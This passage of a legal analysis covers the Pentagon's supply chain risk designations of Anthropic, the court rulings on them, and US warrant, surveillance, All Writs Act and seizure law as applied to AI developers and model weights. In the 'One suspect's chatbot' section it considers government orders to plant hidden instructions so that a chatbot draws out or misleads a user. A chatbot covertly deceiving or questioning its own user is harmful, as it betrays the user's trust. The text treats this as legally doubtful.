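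Both statutes authorize the government to keep a product out of its own systems, including systems that contractors build for it. Neither authorizes an order to change a model or lets the secretary bar defense contractors from dealing with a company in their private business.

The difference between the definitions mattered most. One refers to an "adversary" who "subverts" a system, which suggests an enemy, while the other refers to "any person" who "manipulates" a product, which could include a supplier acting in good faith. But both definitions list sabotage and malicious functions first, and judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. On that reading, "manipulate" would also require something close to bad faith.

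### The California ruling

Judge Lin ruled on August 27, 2026, without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the important facts. Anthropic won on four of its five claims, but the judge did not hold every agency liable.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The government's lawyers argued that a position in a contract negotiation is not speech, and that Anthropic's refusal would have led to the same measures even if the company had said nothing in public.

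Lin rejected both arguments. She held that Anthropic had been discussing how far the government should go in using advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a negotiation. Most of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth's post denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's public statements among the reasons not to trust it. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and recorded no supply chain concern.

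She also relied on a government brief saying that the Department feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this to mean that accepting Hegseth's terms would not have saved the company. That inference is weaker than the rest of her reasoning, because the Department would have had much less reason to distrust a company that had just accepted the terms.

The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, so Fifth Amendment due process required it to give the company notice and a chance to respond beforehand unless the matter was urgent. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied the same rule to Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Department had labeled a Chinese military company.

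Notice would have been useful in this case because Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to delivered copies of Claude. Michael's main fear was that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael repeated this fear in a sworn statement on March 17, but a further statement a week later omitted it and discussed only the risk from future versions.

The California court held that the definition in section 3252 is about "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the government had no specific reason to think the company would turn to sabotage. Lin reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the secretary if stubbornness in a negotiation could make a supplier an adversary.

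The Department had also skipped some of the required steps. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. Six identical letters to congressional committees left out the explanation the statute requires. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided the risk assessment instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

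The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order that contractors boycott the company. Its lawyers argued that a court should therefore assume he had not meant it literally. Lin was not persuaded, because the Department could enforce the order quietly by giving no more work to contractors that ignored it.

Courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the stated reasons are not the real ones. Lin inferred from the timing, the changing explanations and the thin record that officials had built a case for a conclusion Hegseth had already announced. Michael's "very close" email supported this inference because it was hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was hostile.

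Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, finding that the company had not shown that the order clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The ban was still unlawful because it was retaliatory and came without due process, so the ruling leaves open whether a president could issue a similar order for a legitimate reason. Anthropic also claimed that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority. That claim succeeded against nine agencies, including the Department of War, but failed against five others, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions.

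Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive set aside. The government could still end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Lin could not rule on the section 4713 designation because the statute allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit. At the argument there in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth about such an unpredictable technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that in early June the Department considered Anthropic's objections and reaffirmed the designation.

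On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also noted that a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

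The opinion discusses at length how Anthropic trains Claude. The company has disabled some tasks outright, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons. It also trains the model to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles about matters such as privacy and political freedom. Amodei had said the aim was to give Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The majority reasoned that this training made Anthropic's values part of every new version, and that the company's lack of access to delivered copies therefore did not fully resolve the concern.

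None of this amounts to sabotage, and the majority does not accuse Anthropic of planning any when it summarizes its reasons. The ruling therefore depends on reading "manipulate" to include changes that a supplier makes without a bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's account of the threats supported the opposite conclusion.

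The majority's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word, but if routine safety training can count as manipulation, an agency head could find a supply chain risk in almost any commercial model. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The main remaining limits would be the findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and judges tend to defer to officials on both when national security is at stake.

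The court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. On the speech claim, it held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that officials considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. The California ruling instead treated the company's public criticism of the Department's demand as the relevant speech. A court that looks only for hostility to Anthropic's views on regulation will find less evidence of retaliation than one that also considers what officials wrote about its conduct in the press.

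The majority found the notice sufficient because the Department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair chance to object. Section 4713 permits notice and objections to follow the exclusion in urgent cases. Anthropic (2026) had stated in its brief that it did not receive the determination itself, dated March 3, until March 19.

Judge Henderson dissented. She had already criticized Hegseth's decision at the May argument, as Bloomberg Government reported.

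### What is left after both rulings

The two rulings are compatible because they concern different acts under different statutes. Conduct that does not make a company an "adversary" under section 3252 may still count as manipulation by "any person" under section 4713. Only the California court considered the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott order. A judge could also conclude that the Department would have removed Claude from its own systems because of the contract term alone, but that only a wish to punish Anthropic explains a ban at agencies with no military role.

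The findings on motive are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day, during the same quarrel. One court found that he was retaliating for speech, and the other that he was responding to a refusal. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued in March that punishing a company for declining to take part in something is not automatically punishment for speech. But it also treated the insults from Trump and Hegseth as "essentially admissions" that Anthropic's speech was part of what angered them. This supports Lin's finding on the public ban and the boycott. It is less decisive for the section 4713 designation, since officials can have mixed motives and the government wins if the lawful one would have been enough.

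In practice, the Department needed the courts to uphold only one of its designations. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's decision supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Under the California ruling, civilian agencies may use Claude again, and an aircraft manufacturer's accountants may keep using it. But other agency heads can also use section 4713. A president who wanted a broader ban could ask each of them to make a separate determination, and any challenge would go to the D.C. Circuit.

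For a company of Anthropic's size, the boycott order was the more powerful threat. Its agreement with the Department was worth far less than the billions of dollars it expected to lose from the full set of measures, including 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers. Striking down the order does not remove all of that pressure, because a contractor may still drop Claude out of caution. Banning Claude everywhere is simpler than proving that no employee has used it on a military project. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors after the September ruling to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

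### Should a vendor be able to limit lawful military use?

The legal arguments stem from a disagreement about who should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company".

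The government's case starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the laws of war and surveillance, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. On this view, a commander should not have to wonder whether a supplier will object to an operation the law permits. The Department said it had already met this problem when, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to another vendor questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Thayer (2026) made the accountability argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

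Ending Anthropic's own contract might not remove that uncertainty, because a defense company could build Claude into a system it sells to the military. The Department argued that its ordinary purchasing powers did not deal adequately with subcontractors. This is the best practical reason for a formal exclusion, but Lin discounted it because Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it and because existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

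Anthropic replies that a limit written into a contract is not a veto over operations. The Department knew about the two prohibitions before it signed and could buy from another company if it disliked them. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Amodei had also confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the operation at issue. Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" rested on the company's offer to consider exceptions by telephone. That offer would have loosened the restrictions, although a commander who needed an exception at night might not have seen it as a loosening.

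Accountability to voters is a good reason for the government to have the final say over military policy. But it doesn't follow that a private company must supply the means for every lawful policy, or that its product is dangerous if it refuses.

The government's conduct makes the claim of danger harder to accept. According to Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out in its request to suspend the designation that the Department required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. A phase-out alone is weak evidence, because removing software abruptly can also endanger an operation. The later dealings over Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, are stronger evidence. In April, while the section 4713 designation was in force, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. News reports from around that time indicated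 that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it.

### The pending appeals

On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (rehearing en banc). According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the panel's decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. However, three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few of these requests. The designation stays in force in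 the meantime because the panel refused in April to suspend it.

On April 2, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final ruling in August. To overturn that ruling, the government would ordinarily have to file a new appeal. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's September decision, so it could uphold Lin's findings on retaliation even if that decision stands.

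## Warrants, surveillance directives and court orders to assist

A developer can avoid most procurement pressure by giving up government customers, but police and intelligence agencies also have powers over companies that sell nothing to the state. They normally use these powers to collect evidence about a company's users, but in a few situations they could use them to obtain model weights, mainly when the model itself is evidence. Forcing a developer to change a model's behavior would be much harder, because the laws that require companies to assist investigators tie that assistance to a particular search or act of surveillance.

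### Warrants and subpoenas

To get a federal search warrant, agents must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime, or property that someone used to commit one, in a particular place. The federal rules count information as property and let agents copy electronic files to examine later. A grand jury subpoena is easier to get because a prosecutor can issue one without a judge's approval. A company that objects has to convince a court that the demand is unreasonable or oppressive.

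The rules for warrants and subpoenas do not exempt model weights. If prosecutors suspected a startup of stealing a rival's model, requesting both sets of weights for comparison would be a fairly ordinary request for evidence. The rival would probably offer to let experts examine its weights on a computer it controls, as OpenAI did with its training data when the New York Times sued it for copyright infringement. If agents took a copy anyway, they would hold it for that investigation. A judge's approval to seize the model as evidence would not authorize an agency to use it for other work. Warrants and subpoenas also cover only what already exists, so neither can compel a developer to retrain a model.

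The known demands from 2025 and 2026 were for chats. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, part of the Stored Communications Act, lets the government obtain the contents of stored messages from an online service, generally with a warrant. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of several child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared some of the prompts. The warrant required OpenAI to identify whoever had entered those prompts and to supply that person's other conversations and payment details. OpenAI turned over a spreadsheet, although the agents seem to have identified their suspect by other means. To identify a person from their prompts, a company may have to search many users' chats.

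A civil court imposed a broader demand in May 2025, when the magistrate judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. In January 2026 the district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The preservation order changed how OpenAI handled most users' data but did not affect the model.

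A judge can also forbid a provider from telling a user about a warrant if the news might, for example, lead the user to flee or destroy evidence.

### National security letters

The FBI can demand some records without a judge's approval by sending a national security letter. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* counts five statutory provisions that authorize such letters. The provision for communications companies is 18 U.S.C. § 2709, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*. The FBI director, or a senior official such as the head of a field office, must certify that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation aimed at preventing international terrorism or spying. The letter must also specify a person, entity, telephone number or account.

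The subsection on what the FBI may request lists only a customer's name, address, length of service, and local and long-distance toll billing records. The section's opening sentence also mentions "electronic communication transactional records", which sounds broad enough to include a log of someone's chatbot sessions, but the Department of Justice's *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* concludes that the FBI may request only the four listed items. A letter therefore cannot obtain prompts or model weights. An AI company might also argue that a chatbot is not a communication service, because its users exchange messages with a machine.

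The secrecy rule is strict given how limited the records are. An FBI official can impose it by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may then tell only its lawyers, the people whose help it needs to comply, and anyone else the FBI approves, all of whom must also keep the secret. If the company asks for judicial review, the government has to justify the secrecy in court. Since 2015, companies have been able to publish the number of letters they receive as a range, such as 0 to 499.

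### Duties to help with surveillance

Wiretap laws require companies to help investigators as well as hand over records. When a judge approves a wiretap in a criminal case and investigators ask for help, the U.S. Code (1994) requires the order to direct the company to provide "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary to accomplish the interception".

Congress had used almost the same wording in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a court that hears the government's applications in secret. To watch someone under the Act's original procedure, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the account or place in question. The Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978), places the duty to assist on a "communication or other common carrier, landlord, custodian, or other specified person".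 A chatbot company would qualify as a specified person if the order named it. It would have to keep the surveillance secret and interfere as little as possible with its service to the target.

Compelled help must be "necessary" to the surveillance. This limit protects model weights because a chatbot company can copy a user's messages from its own servers, and investigators can read those messages without the model.

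The Act's separate power over business records is of little use against an AI developer. It applies to common carriers (which the U.S. Code defines as businesses that transport people or property), storage facilities, hotels and vehicle rental companies.

### Section 702 directives

Section 702, which Congress added to the Act in 2008, removed the need for a separate court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a certification describing their procedures. If the court approves it, they can collect intelligence for up to a year on foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. The government had 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to official figures in anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

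The two officials can then send a directive to a company. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the company must immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". This wording omits the word "technical", which appears in the 1978 law, so the duty is, if anything, slightly broader. The government pays the company at the prevailing rate, and nobody can sue the company for complying. The company must help in a way that protects the secrecy of the collection, and keep any records of it under security procedures that the two officials approve. The section relies on these duties and has no separate gag clause with exceptions like the one for national security letters.

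The U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* lists the companies that must comply in its opening definitions. The list originally covered telephone carriers, email and messaging services, companies that store or process data for the public, and other communication providers with access to messages. In April 2024 Congress added "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, or might do so. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. Congress made the change after the surveillance court ruled that the older list didn't cover one company, reportedly a data center operator. The Justice Department promised to use the new clause only for that type of provider, but the statute contains no such limit.

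The older list probably already covered chatbot companies, because they process data for the public. The new clause removes much of the remaining doubt. It also covers the owner of the data center where a chatbot runs, so an agency might be able to approach the owner without the developer knowing.

The government could not easily use a Section 702 directive to obtain an American developer's weights. Section 702 forbids targeting anyone known to be in the United States, or Americans abroad, and American companies count as Americans for this purpose. A foreign developer that keeps its weights with an American cloud provider is more exposed, because it is a foreign entity abroad, its models may well interest intelligence agencies, and the provider has to assist. No public ruling addresses such a case, but the text of the law seems to allow the government to obtain the weights this way.

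### An expired law that companies must still obey

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection under it has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorizations and directives stay in force until their own expiry dates. The court reportedly approved the latest certification in March. According to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Until then, the companies keep their immunity, and the court can still hold them in contempt for disobeying a directive.

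A company that received its first directive in December 2026 would have a better argument. The transition rule preserves directives already "issued" under the section, and the company could argue that nobody can issue a new one under a repealed law. The government would answer that the March authorization is still in force and includes the power to issue directives. That answer is plausible, but the published rulings do not settle the point.

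Supporters of the program want to renew it before the new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, but negotiators had not settled the question by November 18. The public debate is mostly about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages, but the definition of a provider matters more for AI companies. H.R. 8035 would extend the section unchanged, while S. 3893 would narrow that definition and add a warrant requirement.

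If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to return to individual court orders once the authorization runs out. In June two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, suggested drafting an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order might authorize agencies to collect intelligence by other means, but it could not easily replace companies' statutory duty to help or their immunity from lawsuits.

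### Fighting a directive in secret

A company that objects to a section 702 directive can petition the surveillance court to change it or set it aside. The presiding judge must assign the petition to a judge within 24 hours. That judge has five days to reject a frivolous petition and 30 days from the assignment to decide any other, although the court can extend these limits for good cause. The judge can change the directive or set it aside only if it fails to meet the section's requirements or is otherwise unlawful, and it stays in force unless the judge does so. If the company refuses to comply, the attorney general can ask the same court to compel it. Either side can appeal to a special court of review and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

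All of this happens under seal. If the government asks, the judge must read its classified submissions without showing them to the company's lawyers.

Yahoo made a challenge of this kind by refusing to obey directives under the Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary forerunner of section 702. The government asked the court to compel it. The law expired while the case was pending, but the court held that the directives remained in effect. In August 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review ruled that the directives were lawful and compliance "obligatory". The government had sought a fine of $250,000 a day if Yahoo kept refusing. The public did not learn which company had brought the case until 2013. Anthropic, by contrast, could publicize its dispute with the Department of War from the start and draw on outside support, which a company fighting a directive cannot do.

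### The All Writs Act

When no other statute requires the help they want, prosecutors can seek an order under the All Writs Act. This 1789 law lets federal courts issue orders that are necessary or appropriate in aid of their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law".

The leading case on using it against a company is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had a court order to record the numbers that suspects dialed. The telephone company gave them some information but refused to lease them the lines they needed to install the equipment discreetly. The Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four on this point. HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case*, a reprint of a later government filing, picks out three factors from the decision:

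- The company was not "so far removed from the underlying controversy" that a court could not fairly compel its help.
- The order did not place an undue burden on it.
- The agents needed its help to carry out the search.

The ruling was easy to limit to its facts. New York Telephone was a regulated monopoly that already used pen registers for its own purposes, and the government was going to pay it for its help. The Court also noted that the company had no substantial interest in refusing.

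In February 2016 the FBI relied on this decision to seek much more from Apple. Agents had a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used before a shooting that killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help them guess the passcode by disabling the feature that could erase the phone after ten wrong guesses, letting agents enter guesses electronically, and removing the delays between guesses. The order suggested that Apple write software that would run only on that phone, but let it propose another method.

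Apple refused and asked the court to withdraw the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the tool would endanger other customers once it existed, and that forcing Apple to write code was compelled speech. The day before the hearing in March, the government said it might have another way in, and a week later it dropped the case. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the FBI had bought a tool from a third party. The judge had issued the order before hearing from Apple and never ruled on its objections.

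The other dispute, in Brooklyn, concerned a drug dealer's iPhone with an older operating system. Apple could get data off such phones without writing new software, and had done so in dozens of earlier cases, so the government was asking for less than in the first dispute. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein nevertheless denied the request in *In re Apple, Inc* (2016), because he thought Congress had considered making companies like Apple give this kind of help and had chosen not to. He wrote that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer" (quoted in Rozenshtein). The government asked a district judge to overrule him, then withdrew in April because someone had supplied the passcode.

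One magistrate judge granted an order and another refused one. No appeals court reviewed either ruling, and magistrate judges' rulings do not bind other courts.

For an AI developer, the Act's most useful limit is that an order must aid a case or warrant already before the court. Hegseth could not have used it to get Claude without usage limits, because no court proceeding depended on Claude working that way, but the FBI might use it to open one suspect's account. Retraining a model would cost far more than leasing a telephone line, and the developer would have an obvious interest in refusing.

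### Who designs the system?

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act in 1994, when telephone companies were moving to digital equipment that the FBI worried it would be unable to tap. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a carrier's systems must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them. In 2005 regulators extended this duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

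In return, Congress limited what officials could demand. The Act does not authorize law enforcement agencies to require or forbid any "specific design" of equipment, services or features. A carrier must decrypt a customer's messages only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it (*47 USCA s 1001*).

The duty to build in access does not apply to "information services", which include services for generating, storing and retrieving information. A chatbot almost certainly fits that description, so an AI developer has no duty under the 1994 Act to make its model easy to monitor. British and Australian officials can issue notices that require companies to build such capabilities, but the United States has no general equivalent.

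The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act does not authorize the government to dictate a product's design, but this limit does not rule out authority under other laws. In the Apple cases, government lawyers argued that a company with no duty to prepare its system in advance could still have to help once a judge had issued a warrant. Judge Orenstein thought that Congress had deliberately exempted such companies, and that a court should not use the All Writs Act of 1789 to undo that choice. His view is more persuasive for an order to redesign a product than for one to retrieve a file, because Congress's restriction concerns design.

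### Lavabit's keys

The closest known precedent for a demand for model weights involved Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record who was communicating with one Lavabit user, later identified as Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor. Lavabit encrypted the traffic between its servers and its users, so the FBI could not read it without the company's private keys, the secret data that unlocks encrypted traffic. The same keys protected all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users.

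Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered for $3,500 to write software that would collect the information on the one account. The government declined, partly because it wanted the data in real time, and a judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys. Levison supplied them on paper, in 11 pages of tiny type that agents would have had to enter by hand. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he provided an electronic copy. Levison did so after two days and closed the business. A secrecy order stopped him from telling his customers why.

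In April 2014 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the contempt ruling because Lavabit had not properly raised its main arguments in the lower court. The appeals court did not decide whether the surveillance laws allow the government to demand a key that exposes every customer.

Model weights resemble the encryption key in the Lavabit case in some ways. Both are valuable secret files that a company can copy in moments, and taking a copy of either to investigate one person affects everyone else who uses the service. Lavabit shows that a judge may order a company to hand over such a file despite that effect, and may reject a narrower offer from the company.

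The main difference is that the FBI needed Lavabit's keys to read the traffic, but it does not need a model's weights to read a user's chats. Weights are also worse to lose. Lavabit could have replaced its keys within a day, and closing the service left them nearly worthless for future surveillance. A developer cannot quickly replace a leading model, and if the developer shut down in protest, the government could keep running its copy.

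### One suspect's chatbot

Suppose the FBI has probable cause to believe that a chemistry student in Ohio works for a foreign intelligence service, and knows the student uses a commercial chatbot every day. It asks the developer for live copies of the chats. This is ordinary surveillance, which the surveillance court could order under the 1978 procedure. The developer would copy the messages as they pass through its servers, and the model would behave as before.

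The Bureau might then ask for an alert whenever the student mentions a certain chemical. The developer could set its existing detection software to watch that one account. A judge would probably accept this as technical assistance, since it is a more selective version of what the order already allows.

If the Bureau next wanted the chatbot to ask the student about contacts abroad, the developer could comply without retraining the model, by adding a hidden instruction to the student's account. That might take an engineer an afternoon, so the developer could hardly claim an undue burden as Apple did. Its better argument is that surveillance means acquiring communications that a person makes, whereas this order would have the company create new ones to draw the student out. The statutory duty does not clearly extend that far. If prosecutors had already charged the student, the Sixth Amendment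 would be another obstacle, because it bars the government from using an undercover agent to draw out statements about the charges without a lawyer present. A chatbot asking questions for the FBI could well count as such an agent.

An order to give the student false answers would be even harder to defend. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit considered a case in which the FBI had used a car's emergency assistance system to listen to passengers' conversations. The customer could not use the system to call for help while agents were listening. The court held that this interfered with the service more than the wiretap law allows. A chatbot that misleads its user similarly fails to provide its main service.

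The FBI might turn to the All Writs Act to fill these gaps. But the Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts should follow a statute that specifically addresses a subject, rather than the All Writs Act. The surveillance laws already set out what help a company must give with listening, and a judge would need a good reason to require it to help with deception too.

### A change for every user

A warrant must describe the particular place that agents will search, and individual surveillance orders require facts about a particular target. An order to change the model for everyone would affect millions of people whom no judge has found reason to investigate. If developers trained a reporting behavior into the weights, for example, every user of that version would get it.

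Yahoo is a troubling example in the other direction. In October 2016 Reuters reported that the company had secretly searched all its customers' incoming email for US intelligence the year before. According to the New York Times, the surveillance court had ordered the search, and Yahoo had adapted a system it used to find spam and child abuse images to look for a digital signature linked to a foreign terrorist organization. If these accounts are right, the court accepted that a company could be required to scan everyone's messages to find a few. The order is secret, so nobody outside can test its reasoning or tell how far it would extend.

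A chatbot company's detection software resembles Yahoo's spam filter, and an agency could ask for a similar search of every user's prompts. An agency would find it much harder to justify retraining the model as necessary, because a filter can find the same prompts without changing the weights, and a hidden instruction can change the model's behavior for one account.

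## Seizing model weights or a company under US law

A search warrant can give investigators a copy of a model as evidence, but it does not let an agency use that copy for its own work. The federal government would need a law authorizing it to take the weights for its own use or to take over the company, and it would normally have to pay the owner. No federal seizure law mentions AI models. Congress wrote most of those still in force in the first half of the twentieth century, with factories in mind.

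### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. A nationwide steelworkers' strike was due to begin a few hours later. Sawyer directed the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

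The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from a statute or the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes. Black also held that commanding the armed forces does not let the president take private property at home to keep production going.

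The government had argued that judges should not block the seizure, because the companies could seek compensation afterwards. The Court disagreed because the damage from having someone else run a business is hard to measure, and because it was doubtful that owners could recover anything for a seizure that officials had no authority to make.

Lawyers now cite Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion more often than Black's. Jackson thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and described three situations:

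- **Congress has authorized the act.** The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will probably lose.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** This is a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on events.
- **The act conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president's power is at its weakest, and judges should examine the claim with caution.

If a president ordered the Department of War to copy Claude's weights from Anthropic's servers without citing a statute, government lawyers would argue that Congress has never addressed model weights. That would put the order in the "twilight zone", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority. Justice Jackson rejected a similar argument in the steel seizure case. He concluded that Congress had not left the subject open, because it had already passed laws on seizing plants and condemning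 property, each with its own conditions. Several of those laws are still in force.

The president also no longer has the power best suited to such a seizure. The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition materials and property, but Congress let that title lapse on June 30, 1953, and formally repealed it in 2009 (Neenan and Nicastro 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). A court would probably treat a seizure order much as Jackson treated Truman's, though a president could argue that letting a power expire is different from forbidding its use. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a presidential settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements, but there is no comparable history of presidents seizing software.

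The government would have a better case for taking a copy of the weights that it already held. Black distinguished older rulings about commanders in a theater of war, and Justice William O. Douglas also treated seizures connected with military operations as a separate matter. If the Department extracted the weights of a Claude model running on its own network during a war, it could describe this as an operational decision. Anthropic would probably call it both a breach of contract and a taking.

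### Laws for seizing factories

Section 3816 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, does not require a war or a declared emergency before the president can seize a company's plant. The section comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948, one of two statutes whose conditions Truman's lawyers admitted they had not met when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

The president must first decide that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. An agency then places a compulsory order with a company whose "plant, mine, or other facility" can produce the goods or readily switch to producing them. If the company refuses, misses the deadline or supplies the wrong kind or quality, the president may take immediate possession of the facility and operate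 it, and the government pays rent. Anyone who willfully refuses to fill the order or give it priority commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

This wording does not fit model weights well. In 2015 a federal appeals court held, in a trade case about digital models of teeth, that "articles" meant material things, not data sent over the internet. Officials could try to avoid that reading by ordering the model on a physical drive, but they would still have to show that Congress had authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces. That would be difficult for a product that civilians also use.

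The power to take possession fits even less well, because it covers the facility and not the product. Developers often rent their computers from a cloud provider, which would not have refused the government's order. If the developer owned the data center, the government could arguably run the models stored there to fill its order. But the section allows only temporary possession and does not let officials keep a copy of the weights when they return the building.

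Congress also requires the president to notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and wait through 60 days of continuous session, during which either chamber may pass a resolution of disapproval. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling against vetoes by a single chamber probably makes such a resolution unenforceable, though the waiting period may still apply. Anthropic's agreement with the Department, worth up to $200 million, would have exceeded the threshold.

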